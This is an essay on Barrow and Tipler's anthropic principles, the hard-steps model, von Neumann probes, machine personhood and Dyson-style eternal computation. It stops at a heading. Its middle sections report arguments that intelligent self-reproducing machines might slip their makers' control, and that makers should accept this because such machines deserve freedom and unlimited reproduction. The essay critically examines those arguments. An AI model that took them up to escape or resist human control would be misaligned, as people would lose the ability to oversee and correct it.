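# John D. Barrow on machine intelligence and the future of life in the universe

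## Barrow, Tipler and the anthropic principle before 1986

John D. Barrow (1952–2020) was an English cosmologist and mathematician. He earned his doctorate at Oxford in 1977 under Dennis Sciama, with a thesis on non-uniform models of the universe. He joined the University of Sussex in 1981, later directed its Astronomy Centre, and moved to Cambridge as a professor in 1999. He published more than 500 journal articles and 22 books for general readers, and won the Templeton Prize in 2006 for his writing on the relation between life and the universe.

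Barrow, who was not a computer scientist, entered the history of thought about intelligent machines with *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986), a book of some 700 pages that he wrote with the American mathematical physicist Frank J. Tipler. Most of it concerns physics, biochemistry and the history of arguments from design, but the last two chapters are about the future. In chapter 9, self-reproducing machines with human-level intelligence explore the Galaxy. In chapter 10, Barrow and Tipler treat life as information processing, meaning the running of programs, and ask what kind of universe would let it continue for ever. On that definition, life need not be biological. The crystallographer J. D. Bernal had already imagined, in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), people living in artificial globes in space and replacing their bodies, part by part, with machinery. Barrow and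 Tipler came to the subject from cosmology, through a rule about what observers can expect to see.

### Observers as instruments

Every instrument limits what its user can find. On page 2, Barrow and Tipler give the example of a ratcatcher who concludes that no rats are under six inches long because he has never caught one. He should check whether his traps can catch rats that small.

Human beings are instruments of this sort too. Their bodies depend on carbon, which stars take over ten billion years to make, by the book's estimate. Carbon-based observers therefore could not exist in a much younger universe. Because the universe expands, they could not exist in a much smaller one either. A universe the size of a single galaxy would hold enough matter for a hundred billion suns, but it would have been expanding for less than a year. The size of the universe is therefore poor evidence that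 life must be common in it, since it has to be this big to produce even one inhabited planet.

The same reasoning resolved a puzzle about gravity. Ellis (2011), in *Editorial note to "Large number coincidences and the anthropic principle in cosmology"*, traces the line of thought from Paul Dirac through Robert Dicke to Brandon Carter. Dirac had compared two numbers, each nearly eighty digits long. One is 1/α², where α = Gm²/ħc measures the strength of gravity between two protons (G is Newton's constant, m the proton's mass, ħ Planck's constant divided by 2π, and c the speed of light). The other is the number of protons and neutrons in the observable universe. Dirac thought the match too close for chance. But the second number grows as the universe ages and more of it comes into view, while the first stays fixed if gravity's strength is constant, so to keep them equal he proposed that gravity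 weakens with time.

Dicke pointed out in 1961 that physics needs no such law. The number of particles in view at time t is roughly c³t/(Gm). Observers appear after stars have made carbon and before the stars burn out, so t has to be near the lifetime of a star. Numerical factors aside, that lifetime is ħ/(αmc²), which makes the number of particles 1/α². The two numbers therefore match when there are observers to compare them, and would not match much earlier or later. Barrow and Tipler concede on page 21 that Dicke's argument does not explain why the numbers are so large.

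Carter, who came across Dicke's paper as a postdoc in Cambridge, introduced the term "anthropic principle" in 1973, at a celebration of Copernicus's 500th birthday. Some of his work on the subject, from 1967, had never been published. According to the historical study *Anthropic Reasoning in Cosmology*, a wish to see this work published first motivated Barrow and Tipler to write their book.

### The weak, strong and final principles

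Section 1.2 of the book sets out the definitions. The weak anthropic principle (WAP), on page 16, holds that the observed values of physical and cosmological quantities are not all equally probable, because they have to allow places where carbon-based life can evolve and enough time for it to have done so. The principle describes only a selection effect. Barrow and Tipler treat it as an application of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. They argue that if we could not have existed in any other surroundings, the improbability of ours under a theory should not count against that theory.

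WAP can still help astronomers judge between theories. In the steady-state theory, a rival of the big bang in which the universe has no beginning, nothing connects the timescale of cosmic expansion with the lifetime of a star, so their rough equality is an odd coincidence. In a big bang universe, observers should expect to find it. Astronomers could have counted this as evidence against the steady-state theory before observations ruled it out.

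The strong anthropic principle (SAP), on page 21, is instead a claim about what had to happen. It holds that the universe "must" be of a kind in which life can arise sooner or later. Barrow and Tipler list three interpretations: somebody designed the universe for observers; observers are needed to bring the universe into being (an idea of the physicist John Wheeler); or our universe exists as one of an ensemble of different ones. Carter had also proposed a strong principle, and *The Trouble with "Puddle Thinking"* (2021) complains that Barrow and Tipler caused confusion by reusing his names. Their WAP includes both of Carter's principles, and their SAP gives the word "must" a speculative force that it did not have in his. The confusion could easily have spread, since Ellis counted 1,740 citations of the book in 2011 against 226 of Carter's paper.

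The final anthropic principle (FAP), on page 23, is the only one that concerns the future of intelligence. Under this principle, intelligent information processing must arise in the universe, and "once it comes into existence, it will never die out." The definition does not mention human beings or carbon.

The argument for FAP starts from SAP, which says that life must appear. If life then died out at our stage, before it had affected the universe at large, it would be hard to see why it had to appear in the first place. This argument persuades only readers who already take the "must" in SAP to express a purpose. If our universe is one of a great many, it contains life because some of them were bound to, and that doesn't imply anything about how long life will last. Barrow and Tipler call both SAP and FAP "quite speculative" on page 23, and on page 15 they warn readers not to infer the authors'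 beliefs from the possibilities they explore. FAP is interesting as a conjecture because of the physics it would require, a question the physicist Freeman Dyson had opened in 1979.

### Carter's crucial steps

We cannot infer from the weak anthropic principle that intelligence will last, but Carter found that the principle might have implications for how rare intelligence is and how long the Earth will stay habitable. He published the argument in 1983, and Barrow and Tipler extended it in section 8.7 of *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (pages 556 to 570).

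It starts from a coincidence between two timescales. Evolution took about 4.5 billion years to produce human beings, and the Sun's hydrogen will last about 10 billion years in all. These figures differ by a factor of only about two, although one depends on genes and the other on nuclear physics. Nobody knows how long evolution would take, on average, to produce an intelligent species on a planet like ours if it had unlimited time. If the average were far below 10 billion years, we should expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth. Natural selection without any improbable steps ought to be quick. By the book's formula, a selective advantage of one in a thousand could rewrite a genome of ten billion bits in some 23,000 generations. An average close to 10 billion years would be an unlikely coincidence, because the pace of evolution and the Sun's lifetime are unrelated. The remaining possibility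 is an average far longer than 10 billion years. In that case, most planets lose their sun before an intelligent species evolves, and the few that produce one, which are the only planets with observers, tend to do so late.

Carter attributed the slowness of evolution to a small number of crucial steps, each so improbable that one would not expect it within the time a planet stays habitable. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), he compares such a step to throwing two sixes in a row when there is time for only a dozen throws.

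If n of these steps stand between a bare planet and human beings, and each has a tiny chance of happening in any given year, then the chance that a particular step has happened by time t grows in proportion to t, and the chance that all n have happened grows as tⁿ. On planets where all n steps happen within the habitable period t₀, the chance that the last step has happened by time t is (t/t₀)ⁿ. The average date of the last step is therefore t₀ × n/(n+1), which doesn't depend on the probabilities of the individual steps. The average time left is t₀/(n+1), or the average time elapsed divided by n.

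With one step we should expect to be halfway through the habitable period. With seven we should be seven eighths of the way through, and a history of 4.6 billion years would leave about 0.66 billion. (Wheeler's foreword, on page ix, takes one eighth of the 4.6 billion years, which gives 0.58 billion. That confuses the fraction of the whole period with the fraction of the part already gone.)

The formula needs a value for n. Barrow and Tipler count a step only if it happened once in the history of life, needed many genes, and was essential for an intelligent species. The condition about genes is there because, they argue, traits of that complexity never vanish without leaving traces in some surviving lineage, so a complex trait that looks unique probably is. They offer ten candidates:

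- the genetic code
- aerobic respiration
- the fermentation of glucose to pyruvic acid
- photosynthesis that releases oxygen
- mitochondria, the bodies that supply complex cells with energy
- the apparatus of tiny tubes that separates chromosomes in cell division and forms the long fibres of nerve cells
- a precursor of the eye
- the internal skeleton
- the chordates, the group that includes all backboned animals
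- *Homo sapiens*

They present these as suggestions, and admit that for several of them only DNA sequencing could confirm a single origin.

With ten steps, the Earth has at most 450 million years left. Barrow and Tipler then count every human gene as a step. Using an estimate of 110,000 genes, they reduce this to 41,000 years. That figure deserves little weight because geneticists now put the number of protein-coding genes nearer 20,000, and because the method treats one exact species as the target, although the question was about intelligence.

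Carter had been unwilling to accept any n above two, because the Sun seemed to have some five billion years left. Barrow and Tipler thought this was a mistake, and compared it with nineteenth-century physicists' refusal to accept that the Earth was as old as biologists thought. They took a possible cause of an early end from Michael Hart's computer model of the atmosphere, in which oxygen rises from 21 percent to 25 percent in about 200 million years, enough for fires to destroy most land plants. They had little confidence in the model because it left out too many factors.

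On page 569 they draw the other conclusion, that we are alone in the Galaxy. They call it a testable prediction, since the discovery of intelligent life elsewhere would refute Carter's whole argument. But the formula alone cannot establish this conclusion, because it gives the same answer however improbable the steps are, provided that each is improbable. Two steps with a one-in-ten chance each, taken in order, would still put intelligent life on about one suitable planet in two hundred. For us to be alone in a Galaxy of a hundred billion stars, there would have to be many more steps or much harder ones, and we can learn only from biology whether such steps exist.

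### Were there any crucial steps?

Later work has supported the idea of a short future more than it has supported the list. The Sun is slowly brightening, and climate models now predict that the Earth will stop being habitable, at least for land plants, in about 1.0 to 1.9 billion years, well before the Sun runs out of hydrogen. Carter therefore gave up the limit of two steps, which Barrow and Tipler had been right to challenge. He took the habitable period to be about six billion years, five sixths of which have passed, and estimated that n was between four and eight, with a best fit of five steps, or six if life began on Mars.

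Barrow and Tipler's choice of steps has held up less well. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025), Mills, Macalady and colleagues compared eight published lists of candidate steps. Five of the ten steps from 1986 (respiration, fermentation, the eye precursor, the skeleton and the chordates) appear on no other list, and two others are both part of the origin of complex cells. Counting those two as one leaves four steps: life, photosynthesis, complex cells and humans. Four steps would imply that the Earth stays habitable for about 1.15 billion more years. This agrees with the climate models, but the expected scatter is so wide that the agreement is weak evidence.

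Mills and colleagues, a team of earth scientists and astrophysicists, propose that there were no such steps. They argue that an innovation may look unique because the first organisms to have it took all the available room, because they changed the planet so that it could not evolve again, or because other origins died out. Photosynthesis, for example, filled the air with oxygen and so ended the conditions in which life had begun. They challenge the claim that complex traits always leave traces with the example of *Paulinella*, an amoeba that acquired photosynthetic bodies from bacteria 90 to 140 million years ago, independently of the ancestors of plants and long after them. Biologists know of only three such species. If these had lived and died out more than half a billion years ago, we would probably not know that photosynthetic bodies had been acquired twice.

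They also give a reason why our arrival should have been delayed, which Carter had said was hard to think of. Humans need air with at least 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen. The atmosphere reached that level reliably only around 400 million years ago, so the Earth has been fit for people for about the last 9 percent of its history. Complex cells also needed some oxygen, and probably could not have arisen before about 2.2 billion years ago. On this account, each innovation followed fairly predictably once conditions on Earth allowed it.

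Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted Carter, and their alternative leaves part of his puzzle unsolved, namely why the air took more than four billion of some 5.6 billion habitable years to become breathable. They suggest that the Earth may simply have been slow, and that the air on other planets could become breathable sooner.

Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, accepts the delays but still uses the hard steps model. He extends Carter's formula with a waiting time after each step, during which the planet changes and the next step cannot happen. If the waiting times total 1.5 billion years, the best fit drops from four steps to between two and three, one of which is the emergence of human beings. His candidates for the others are oxygen-producing photosynthesis and, with less confidence, the complex cell.

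Astronomers may be able to decide between the two accounts. If there were no hard steps, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on sufficiently old Earth-like planets. Watson expects that we will almost certainly find none, and would regard finding oxygen alongside a gas it destroys, such as methane, as strong evidence against his view. The question was still open in May 2026, when *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* set out both positions. Under either account, ten steps is too many, so the case for an empty Galaxy has to rest on a few very hard steps or on some other argument.

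### Who wrote what

In 1978, Barrow and Tipler published a paper in *Nature* on the far future of the universe, "Eternity is unstable". In his foreword to *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle*, Wheeler credits Barrow with contributions to astrophysics and cosmology, and Tipler with concepts and theorems in general relativity. The notes to chapter 1 match this description only loosely, citing Barrow's papers on ensembles of possible universes and the number of dimensions of space, and Tipler's on how to interpret a quantum description of the whole universe.

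For most of the book, there is no way to tell whether Barrow or Tipler wrote a given passage. The preface carries both men's initials. Section 8.7 uses "we" throughout as it extends Carter's argument, and the two men also write "we" when they introduce FAP as a new principle of their own. The extended argument and FAP are as much Barrow's as Tipler's.

The exception is Chapter 9, which presents the space-travel argument that other technological species in the Galaxy would already have reached the Solar System, most cheaply by sending self-reproducing probes, and that since they are not here, they do not exist. On page 576 Barrow and Tipler say that "one of us" had developed this argument at length in earlier publications. They do not say there which of them, but Mills and colleagues credit its formal development to Hart and Tipler. The argument was Tipler's before 1986, and Barrow joined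 him in making it in the book.

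## Intelligent machines as persons and as settlers of the Galaxy

The space-travel argument depends on machines that can think and build copies of themselves. Barrow and Tipler argue that such machines would be alive and would be persons. They use this claim to explain why a civilisation would let the machines spread and why it need not fear them.

### Life, programs and persons

On page 515, Barrow and Tipler count a system as living if it can reproduce itself in some environment and contains information that natural selection preserves. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since a mule is alive but cannot reproduce, although many of its cells can. A salt crystal in a strong salt solution also makes more of itself, but it does not count because crystals do not mutate into rival forms that compete for the salt. Barrow and Tipler accept on page 522 that cars do count, because mechanics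 can copy them, much as a cell copies a virus, and rival makes compete for buyers' money. They deliberately left carbon out of the definition. Biologists had earlier defined life by its organic chemistry, and by that standard a self-reproducing machine could never be alive.

The mathematician John von Neumann showed how a machine could reproduce. His design has a constructor, which handles materials, and an information bank, which holds the instructions. The machine builds a second constructor with an empty memory, then copies its instructions into that memory. The new machine can then reproduce in the same way. A universal constructor, the most general kind, can build any device, including itself, given materials and instructions. On page 579, Barrow and Tipler describe a human being as a universal constructor specialised for the surface of the Earth.

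They adapt the intelligence test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In Turing's test, a questioner types questions to a person in one sealed room and a computer in another. If the questioner still can't tell which is which after long questioning, the computer has human-level intelligence. In the version on page 523, the questions concern the fundamental laws of nature, and some of the answers have to be "highly creative" by the standards of human scientists. Most people would fail this version, so the claim that machines can be persons has to rest on a test closer to Turing's original.

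It also rests on Barrow and Tipler's view, stated on page 659, that a human being is a program running on particular hardware, the body. They compare the program to the soul. In principle, a book or a computer disk could store it. A machine that behaved as intelligently as we do would differ from us only in its hardware.

But a Turing test measures only behaviour, so someone who thinks that a person must also have feelings could accept the definition of life and still doubt that the machine is a person. Barrow and Tipler answer by comparing arguments against rights for intelligent computers with nineteenth-century arguments against full rights for black people and women (page 595). The analogy doesn't settle the matter, because black people and women plainly have feelings, while it is in doubt whether machines do.

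On page 136 they estimate the computing power needed to match a brain. They put the brain's memory at between 10¹⁰ and 10¹⁵ bits; the lower figure is one bit for each of ten billion cells. Between 1 and 10 percent of the cells are firing at any time, about 100 times a second. If each firing is one operation, ten billion cells perform 10 to 100 billion operations a second. The book gives 10 to 1,000 billion, but the upper figure would require ten times as many cells, which is close to the modern count of 86 billion. The fastest computer of the day, the Cray-2, performed one billion operations a second. Raw speed was not the main obstacle, since graphics chips for home computers passed 1,000 billion in 2008, long before any computer could pass for a scientist.

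Barrow and Tipler report on page 577 that experts expect a self-reproducing machine with human-level intelligence within a century. A note on page 609 weakens this claim, because the experts had given opinions on intelligent machines without mentioning self-reproduction. In late 2026, AI systems can solve famous open problems in mathematics and do software work that would take a skilled person a day or more, but nobody has built a universal constructor. On page 137, Barrow and Tipler also predicted that we would never completely understand an intelligent computer and that it would sometimes act unpredictably.

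### The probe plan

A von Neumann probe is an interstellar probe that carries a universal constructor with human-level intelligence. On reaching another star, it would mine asteroids and comets, build several copies of itself and its rocket, and launch them at the nearest stars, so its makers would pay only for the first few probes. Then it would explore the system and radio its findings home. It could also found a colony of its makers' species by synthesising fertilised egg cells, growing them in artificial wombs and having robots raise the children.

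The plan came from Tipler. Ornstein (1982) pointed out in *Extraterrestrial intelligence* that Tipler had replaced the human-like colonists of earlier arguments with machines, which are cheaper to support and less fragile. Universe Today's *Why Would an Alien Civilization Send Out Von Neumann Probes* quotes a passage from that earlier debate that matches page 579 almost word for word.

How fast the probes would spread depends on travel time and copying time. On page 583 Barrow and Tipler assume stars five light years apart, a speed of 5 percent of the speed of light, and 100 years for a probe to copy itself. Each step then takes 200 years, so the frontier advances by 0.025 light years a year and crosses a Galaxy 100,000 light years wide in four million years. With 1985 technology, a chemical rocket that swings past Jupiter and fires again close to the Sun can leave the Solar System at about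 90 kilometres a second, or 0.03 percent of the speed of light. At that speed the trip to the next star takes some 17,000 years, the copying time hardly matters, and the probes need about 300 million years to cover the Galaxy.

Barrow and Tipler estimate that a slow probe would cost under $10 billion. They assume that one in 10,000 fails, which was the target of Project Daedalus, a British design study for an interstellar probe. If failures are independent, the chance that three probes all fail is one in a trillion, so $30 billion, roughly the cost of the Apollo programme, would pay for exploring the whole Galaxy. This excludes the cost of inventing the machines, which they expect people to develop for other purposes. They also expect the money to become easier to raise, because raw materials had been getting cheaper relative to wages for 150 years, by a factor of about 2.7 every 50 years.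 If that trend continued for another 800 years, more than five times as long as it had already lasted, $30 billion would be as easy to raise as $4,000 was in 1985, and someone would almost certainly launch a probe.

The argument assumes that every species with radio goes on to launch probes. By the book's figures, about a hundred billion stars are old enough for a species to have evolved there and for its probes to have reached us. Since no probes are here, Barrow and Tipler conclude on page 588 that the chance of a given star producing such a species within five billion years is at most about one in a hundred billion. Multiplied by the number of stars in the Galaxy, this gives about one civilisation, our own.

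The conclusion would still hold if crossing the Galaxy took as long as two billion years. The astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleague William Newman, who assumed that settlers would fill each system before moving on, estimated 750 million years. According to a note on page 610, their model gives about ten billion years if it ignores the gaps between stars, long enough to invalidate the argument, but Newman and Sagan continued to support the shorter figure.

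It is harder to be sure that no probes are in the Solar System. Barrow and Tipler cite two books that debunk UFO reports, but such books could hardly rule out a quiet probe among the asteroids. They answer this objection on page 598 by arguing that visitors would probably have come a billion years ago, when the Earth had only single-celled life and there was nobody to hide from. They add that the visitors would by now have turned the whole asteroid belt into artefacts.

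### Would every civilisation hold back?

Newman and Sagan accepted that probes could cross the Galaxy quickly, but denied that anyone would send them. According to Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* (2012), they argued in a 1983 paper that building such probes would be suicidal, because the machines would multiply unchecked and endanger their makers and any other species they met. A civilisation wise enough to survive its nuclear weapons would therefore also restrain its probes.

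On page 599 Barrow and Tipler answer that no advanced civilisation could enforce the restraint. They draw on the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that knowledge in a complex society is scattered among its members, where no central authority can collect it. Governments can control nuclear weapons because the weapons are expensive and the factories are hard to hide. Once ordinary people can buy a probe, or build one in a small hidden laboratory, some will do so whatever the law says, and only an end to all scientific progress could prevent it.

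This is a good reply to the claim that everyone would hold back, because a single launch would be enough to fill the Galaxy. It is also alarming, because the same reasoning implies that private individuals will one day own nuclear weapons, and Barrow and Tipler "can only hope" that the human species survives this. Perhaps most species destroy themselves before they can build probes, in which case the absence of probes would not show that intelligent species are rare. Barrow and Tipler address this possibility on page 591. If one new civilisation appears in the Galaxy every ten years, as Sagan optimistically estimated, and each lasts only a century, about ten exist at any time, too few and too short-lived to talk to one another.

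### Losing control of the machines

A copying error might remove the part of a probe's program that keeps it obedient, and the copy would then go "into business for itself", as Barrow and Tipler put it (p. 595). Letters to *Physics Today* had raised similar fears in 1982. According to a summary in Science Frontiers, they warned that radiation could alter the machines' goals and that the machines might turn on human beings as competitors.

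Barrow and Tipler give three answers to the worry that makers could lose control of their self-reproducing probes. The makers could tie the control program so closely to the rest of the programming that a copy without it could not reproduce. They could use probes less intelligent than themselves to found colonies, whose inhabitants could destroy any probe that went wrong. Or they might not mind losing control, which Barrow and Tipler consider most likely. Barrow and Tipler argue that a probe with human-level intelligence would be a fellow being with a right to freedom, and an heir to its makers' civilisation. It might be the only lasting heir, since they expect every biological species to die out. Dick (2003), in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, describes Tipler's probes as remaining under the control of a flesh-and-blood species, which fits the first two answers better than the third.

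The first answer deals only with errors that delete the control program. An error that left the program in place but changed what it did could pass to every later copy, and the makers would struggle to find it in a machine they did not fully understand. The second answer relies on the probes to create the colonists who are supposed to police them. Neither answer helps if private individuals can build probes without any safeguard, as Barrow and Tipler had to assume in their reply to Newman and Sagan.

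The safeguards also conflict with the machines' rights. On page 600 Barrow and Tipler say that restricting von Neumann probes would mean restricting "the rights of an ethnic group of people to live and reproduce". If so, it must also be wrong to design a person who can reproduce only while obedient. The makers would then have to free the machines, and the makers' safety would depend on how the freed machines treated them.

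### Would people gain from superior robots?

Barrow and Tipler expected people to gain from intelligent machines. On pages 595 and 596 they argue that a species would benefit from building robots far more intelligent than itself. They base this on the theory of comparative advantage, which shows that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything.

Suppose that in a day a robot can make 100 chairs or 100 drawings, while a person can make ten chairs or one drawing. The robot gives up one drawing for each chair it makes, while the person gives up only a tenth of a drawing. If they trade at half a drawing per chair, the person can make ten chairs, trade four of them for two drawings, and keep six. Working alone, a person who made six chairs would have time for less than half a drawing. The robot also gains, because it gets four chairs for two drawings instead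 of giving up four drawings to make them itself.

The theory is correct, but it doesn't guarantee that the person can earn enough to live on. In the example the robot's time is scarce, whereas Barrow and Tipler's robots can build more robots. Once copies are plentiful, nobody will pay the person more for a day's chairs than it costs to run a copy for a tenth of a day. That might not buy enough food, especially if landowners can earn more by using their fields to power robots.

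Economists have found a similar link between wages and the price of machines. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models firms switching to AI. During the switch, the wage for work that AI can also do equals the price of the AI, so the two fall together. Afterwards, these workers all have jobs producing AI, but their pay depends on what they add to output, which may be more or less than they need. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), competing firms automate more than is efficient, and the excess grows as AI improves. Each firm automates partly to take sales from its rivals, and these gains cancel out when all firms do it. Competition therefore need not lead to the best outcome, though this does not imply that better AI makes society poorer overall.

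In both models, firms buy or run AI, so its earnings can go to human owners. But Barrow and Tipler's robots are free persons and would presumably keep what they earned. So the stronger the case for the machines' rights, the less reason people have to expect a share of the new wealth beyond what they can get by trading.

The theory of comparative advantage also assumes that both sides keep their property and neither uses force. It compares trading with working alone, and leaves out the possibility that the stronger side could gain more by taking the other's land and energy. Barrow and Tipler warn against attacking or trying to enslave the robots, and recall that Frankenstein's monster was kind until people treated it cruelly. But they also argue, on page 597, that no police force can prevent all crime, so we should expect somebody to mistreat a robot sooner or later. Even a well-treated robot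 might want resources that people need.

Their own remarks about rival species make this worry worse. On page 596 they cite the biological principle that two species cannot occupy the same niche in the same territory, and use it to explain why a hostile species would want to colonise the Galaxy first. They leave open whether the principle applies to intelligent species, but they state as fact that a species able to live in space has a niche as large as its solar system, so the niches of two such species must overlap. This would be as true of people and their robots. On page 600 they calculate that a civilisation growing as ours does would use up the Solar System in 5,000 years, which by their figures means doubling its information processing about every 35 years. On page 522 they say that self-reproducing machines might eventually replace carbon-based life entirely.

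People and machines need not go to war even if they need some of the same resources. Machines that need neither air nor farmland might prefer the asteroids, and the two sides could divide the resources they both use. But people would then depend on the machines, as the stronger side, to show restraint, and comparative advantage gives no reason to expect that they would. Barrow and Tipler say that we should fear robot descendants no more than biological ones, who will also eventually evolve away from the human form. But unlike our distant biological descendants, the robots would share the Solar System with people who were still alive.

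### Gardner's review and Tipler's reply

Martin Gardner, who wrote popular books on mathematics and science, reviewed *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* in The New York Review of Books on 8 May 1986. He admired the writing and the research. But he thought Barrow and Tipler had left science behind with the final anthropic principle (FAP), their conjecture that intelligence will never die out, and he renamed it the Completely Ridiculous Anthropic Principle, or CRAP. He attributed the probe argument to Tipler and countered it with Newman and Sagan's remark that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. He did not discuss whether intelligent machines would be persons, or whether people would be safe among them.

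Tipler alone signed the reply that The New York Review of Books printed on 4 December. He wrote "I" when defending the probe argument and "we" when defending FAP. He insisted that the absence of aliens from the Solar System is an observation, and so is evidence about them. He also took Gardner to believe that intelligent machines are a fantasy and that people could restrict the machines' reproduction as they pleased. Gardner had said neither, though he had called FAP a fantasy.

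Tipler argued in a letter that human beings are machines made of organic molecules, so an intelligent machine made of metal would also be a person, and restricting its reproduction would be no more acceptable than restricting a black person's. Gardner's whole reply was "I'm speechless." Barrow did not sign the letter, but the book he wrote with Tipler makes the same claim on page 600. The argument overlooks a consequence of the book's own view of mind. If a person is a program, a machine could copy itself onto any suitable computer in moments, so an unlimited right to reproduce would put far more pressure on everyone else than it does among human beings.

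## Whether intelligence can last for ever: the 1986 physics and later tests

If a person is a program, as Barrow and Tipler held, intelligence can outlive bodies, planets and stars for as long as something can run it. Whether it can last for ever, as the final anthropic principle (FAP) requires, depends on whether the universe can supply energy and memory without end. Barrow and Tipler took up this question in section 10.6 of their book, starting from a proposal Dyson had made seven years earlier.

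### Dyson's ever slower life

In *Time without end*, Dyson (1979) remarked that the few papers he could find on the end of the universe, including Barrow and Tipler's from 1978, read as if their authors were begging not to be taken seriously. He wanted to treat the subject quantitatively. He considered a universe that expands and cools for ever, and assumed that consciousness depends on the structure of a brain rather than its material, so that life could rebuild itself to work at any temperature. His scaling hypothesis was that a creature copied to run at half the temperature would live at half the speed and notice no difference. Each thought would take twice as long and use half the energy, so the creature would need only a quarter of the power.

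Cooling down is not enough, because the creature also has to get rid of its waste heat. The most it can radiate falls with the cube of the temperature, while the heat it produces falls only with the square. It therefore cannot live below a certain temperature, and at that temperature it would eventually use up any finite store of energy. Dyson's solution was for the creature to hibernate, waking for a smaller and smaller fraction of the time and continuing to radiate heat while it sleeps. In his example, the number of thoughts grows without limit, as the fourth root of time, but the total energy used is finite. A society as complex as present-day humanity could live for ever on the energy the Sun gives out in a few hours.

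Dyson saw no such hope in a closed universe, where space is finite and expansion eventually turns into collapse. He calculated that life there would need infinite energy to keep going as the temperature rose.

### What "for ever" means

On page 659, Barrow and Tipler set three conditions for life to last for ever:

1. Information processing continues along at least one path through spacetime, all the way to the end of the universe if it has one.
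2. The total amount of information processed is infinite.
3. The amount of information stored grows without limit.

Only information that can eventually reach the chosen path counts. None of the conditions requires an infinite number of years, because Barrow and Tipler measure the length of a life by the number of thoughts it contains. If each thought takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into twice the time taken by the first, so a life could be endless in this sense even in a universe with a finite future.

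The third condition is needed because a machine with a finite memory would eventually only repeat itself. A memory of three bits has eight possible states, and a memory of n bits has 2ⁿ. Once the machine has been through all of them, it can only return to earlier ones. It might run for ever, but it would have no new thoughts, and Barrow and Tipler conclude on page 661 that its subjective life would be finite. Dyson had raised the same objection to digital memory. He suggested storing information in a quantity such as the angle between two stars, which observers could measure to more and more digits as the universe expanded.

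### The energy cost of a bit

The second law of thermodynamics sets a price on information. On page 661 Barrow and Tipler give the bound as

bits ≤ E/(kT ln 2),

where E is the energy spent, T the temperature of the surroundings and k Boltzmann's constant. The coldest surroundings now available are the radiation left over from the big bang, at about 3 kelvin, so a bit costs at least 3 × 10⁻²³ joules. Converting the whole mass of the Earth into energy would release about 5 × 10⁴¹ joules, enough for roughly 10⁶⁴ bits. For the Galaxy the book gives 10⁸¹ bits, and for all the matter in the visible universe 10⁹⁸. The last figure looks too high, since 10⁸⁰ protons and neutrons, a common estimate, would yield about 10⁹³.

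Computer scientists had already objected that an ideal computer could work reversibly and avoid using up this energy. Barrow and Tipler replied that it would still have to use energy to take in information. The usual view today is that a computer must use up energy when it erases information, and a machine with a finite memory cannot put off erasing for ever.

The bound leaves two ways to process an infinite number of bits. Either the temperature falls towards zero, so that each joule can process more and more bits, or the supply of energy is infinite.

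### Open, flat and closed universes

In an open universe, which is infinite and expands for ever, Barrow and Tipler expect life to spread outwards as a growing sphere, using up the matter at the surface and leaving a desert inside. According to the theories of the time, protons decay after some 10³¹ years and ordinary matter disappears. Life then draws energy from shear, a difference in the universe's rate of expansion between directions. Radiation cools more in directions of faster expansion, and an engine can run on the difference in temperature. Shear energy is available everywhere, so life can move back into the desert. The density of shear energy falls as 1/t², where t is time, but the volume that life controls grows as t³, so the total energy grows as t and provides constant power. The temperature falls as 1/t, so the number of bits processed grows as t².

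A flat universe lies on the boundary between endless expansion and collapse. In the book, life there has only the energy of the leftover electrons and positrons, a finite store that it would have to ration as in Dyson's scheme. If life reduces its power use as 1/t^(4/3), where t is time, the total energy it spends is finite. The temperature falls as 1/t^(2/3), so the number of bits processed still grows without limit, as the cube root of t.

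In a closed universe, the collapse drives the temperature up, so each bit requires more energy than the last. Barrow and Tipler argue that the supply of shear energy rises faster. If t now stands for the time left before the end, the energy grows as 1/t and the temperature only as 1/t^(1/3). The number of bits therefore grows as 1/t^(2/3), which becomes infinite as t reaches zero. It still becomes infinite, though more slowly, if life dumps its waste heat into the surrounding radiation. Shear thus provides the infinite energy that Dyson's closed universe lacked.

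This works only if the collapse is chaotic, with space stretching in one direction while it shrinks in the others, and the directions changing places infinitely many times. Barrow knew this behaviour well, and the chapter's notes cite his papers on it from 1978 onwards. On page 666 he and Tipler admit that quantum gravity might stop the oscillations just before the end. The total would then be finite, however late they stopped.

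### Event horizons and the Omega Point

Life can go on in a closed universe only if every part of the universe also stays in contact with every other part until the end. In most collapsing universes, each observer ends up inside an event horizon, a boundary beyond which signals can never reach that observer. This horizon shrinks to nothing. Barrow and Tipler show on page 668 that the energy inside it shrinks too, so no observer there could process an infinite amount of information, however fast they worked.

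Such a universe ends in a single point. Relativists can define the end of an observer's history by the set of events that could have sent the observer a signal. If every observer can receive signals from everywhere, these sets are identical, so all histories end at the same point. Barrow and Tipler call it the omega point, and write it with capitals if life survives to reach it.

They took the name from Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist whose ideas they discuss in chapter 3. Teilhard expected human minds, crowded together on a round Earth, to converge on a final unity. In Barrow and Tipler's version, the convergence takes place across the whole universe and can be stated in terms of general relativity.

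Hardly any closed universe would have an omega point by chance, so life would have to create one. Barrow and Tipler suggest (p. 673) that a civilisation filling the universe could apply small forces at the right moments to remove the horizons in one direction after another, infinitely many times. By the end, the civilisation would have stored everything that it is logically possible to know.

Barrow and Tipler point out many of the difficulties themselves. Steering a chaotic collapse may be impossible. Memory would require new particle states at higher and higher energies, but many physicists expected a "great desert", a vast range of energies with no new particles. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein had derived a limit on the information that a region of given size and energy can hold, which could rule out unlimited storage in a universe shrinking to nothing. Barrow and Tipler assume on page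 671 that this limit does not apply where there are no event horizons, but say that this needs investigation. They call the section a "preliminary survey", and their preference for a closed universe is "only a weak prediction".

On page 668 they also write that FAP fails if the universe keeps expanding and has a positive cosmological constant, a constant energy of empty space that makes the expansion accelerate for ever. Event horizons then form, information processing dies out and, in their words, "indefinite survival is ruled out".

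### The accelerating universe

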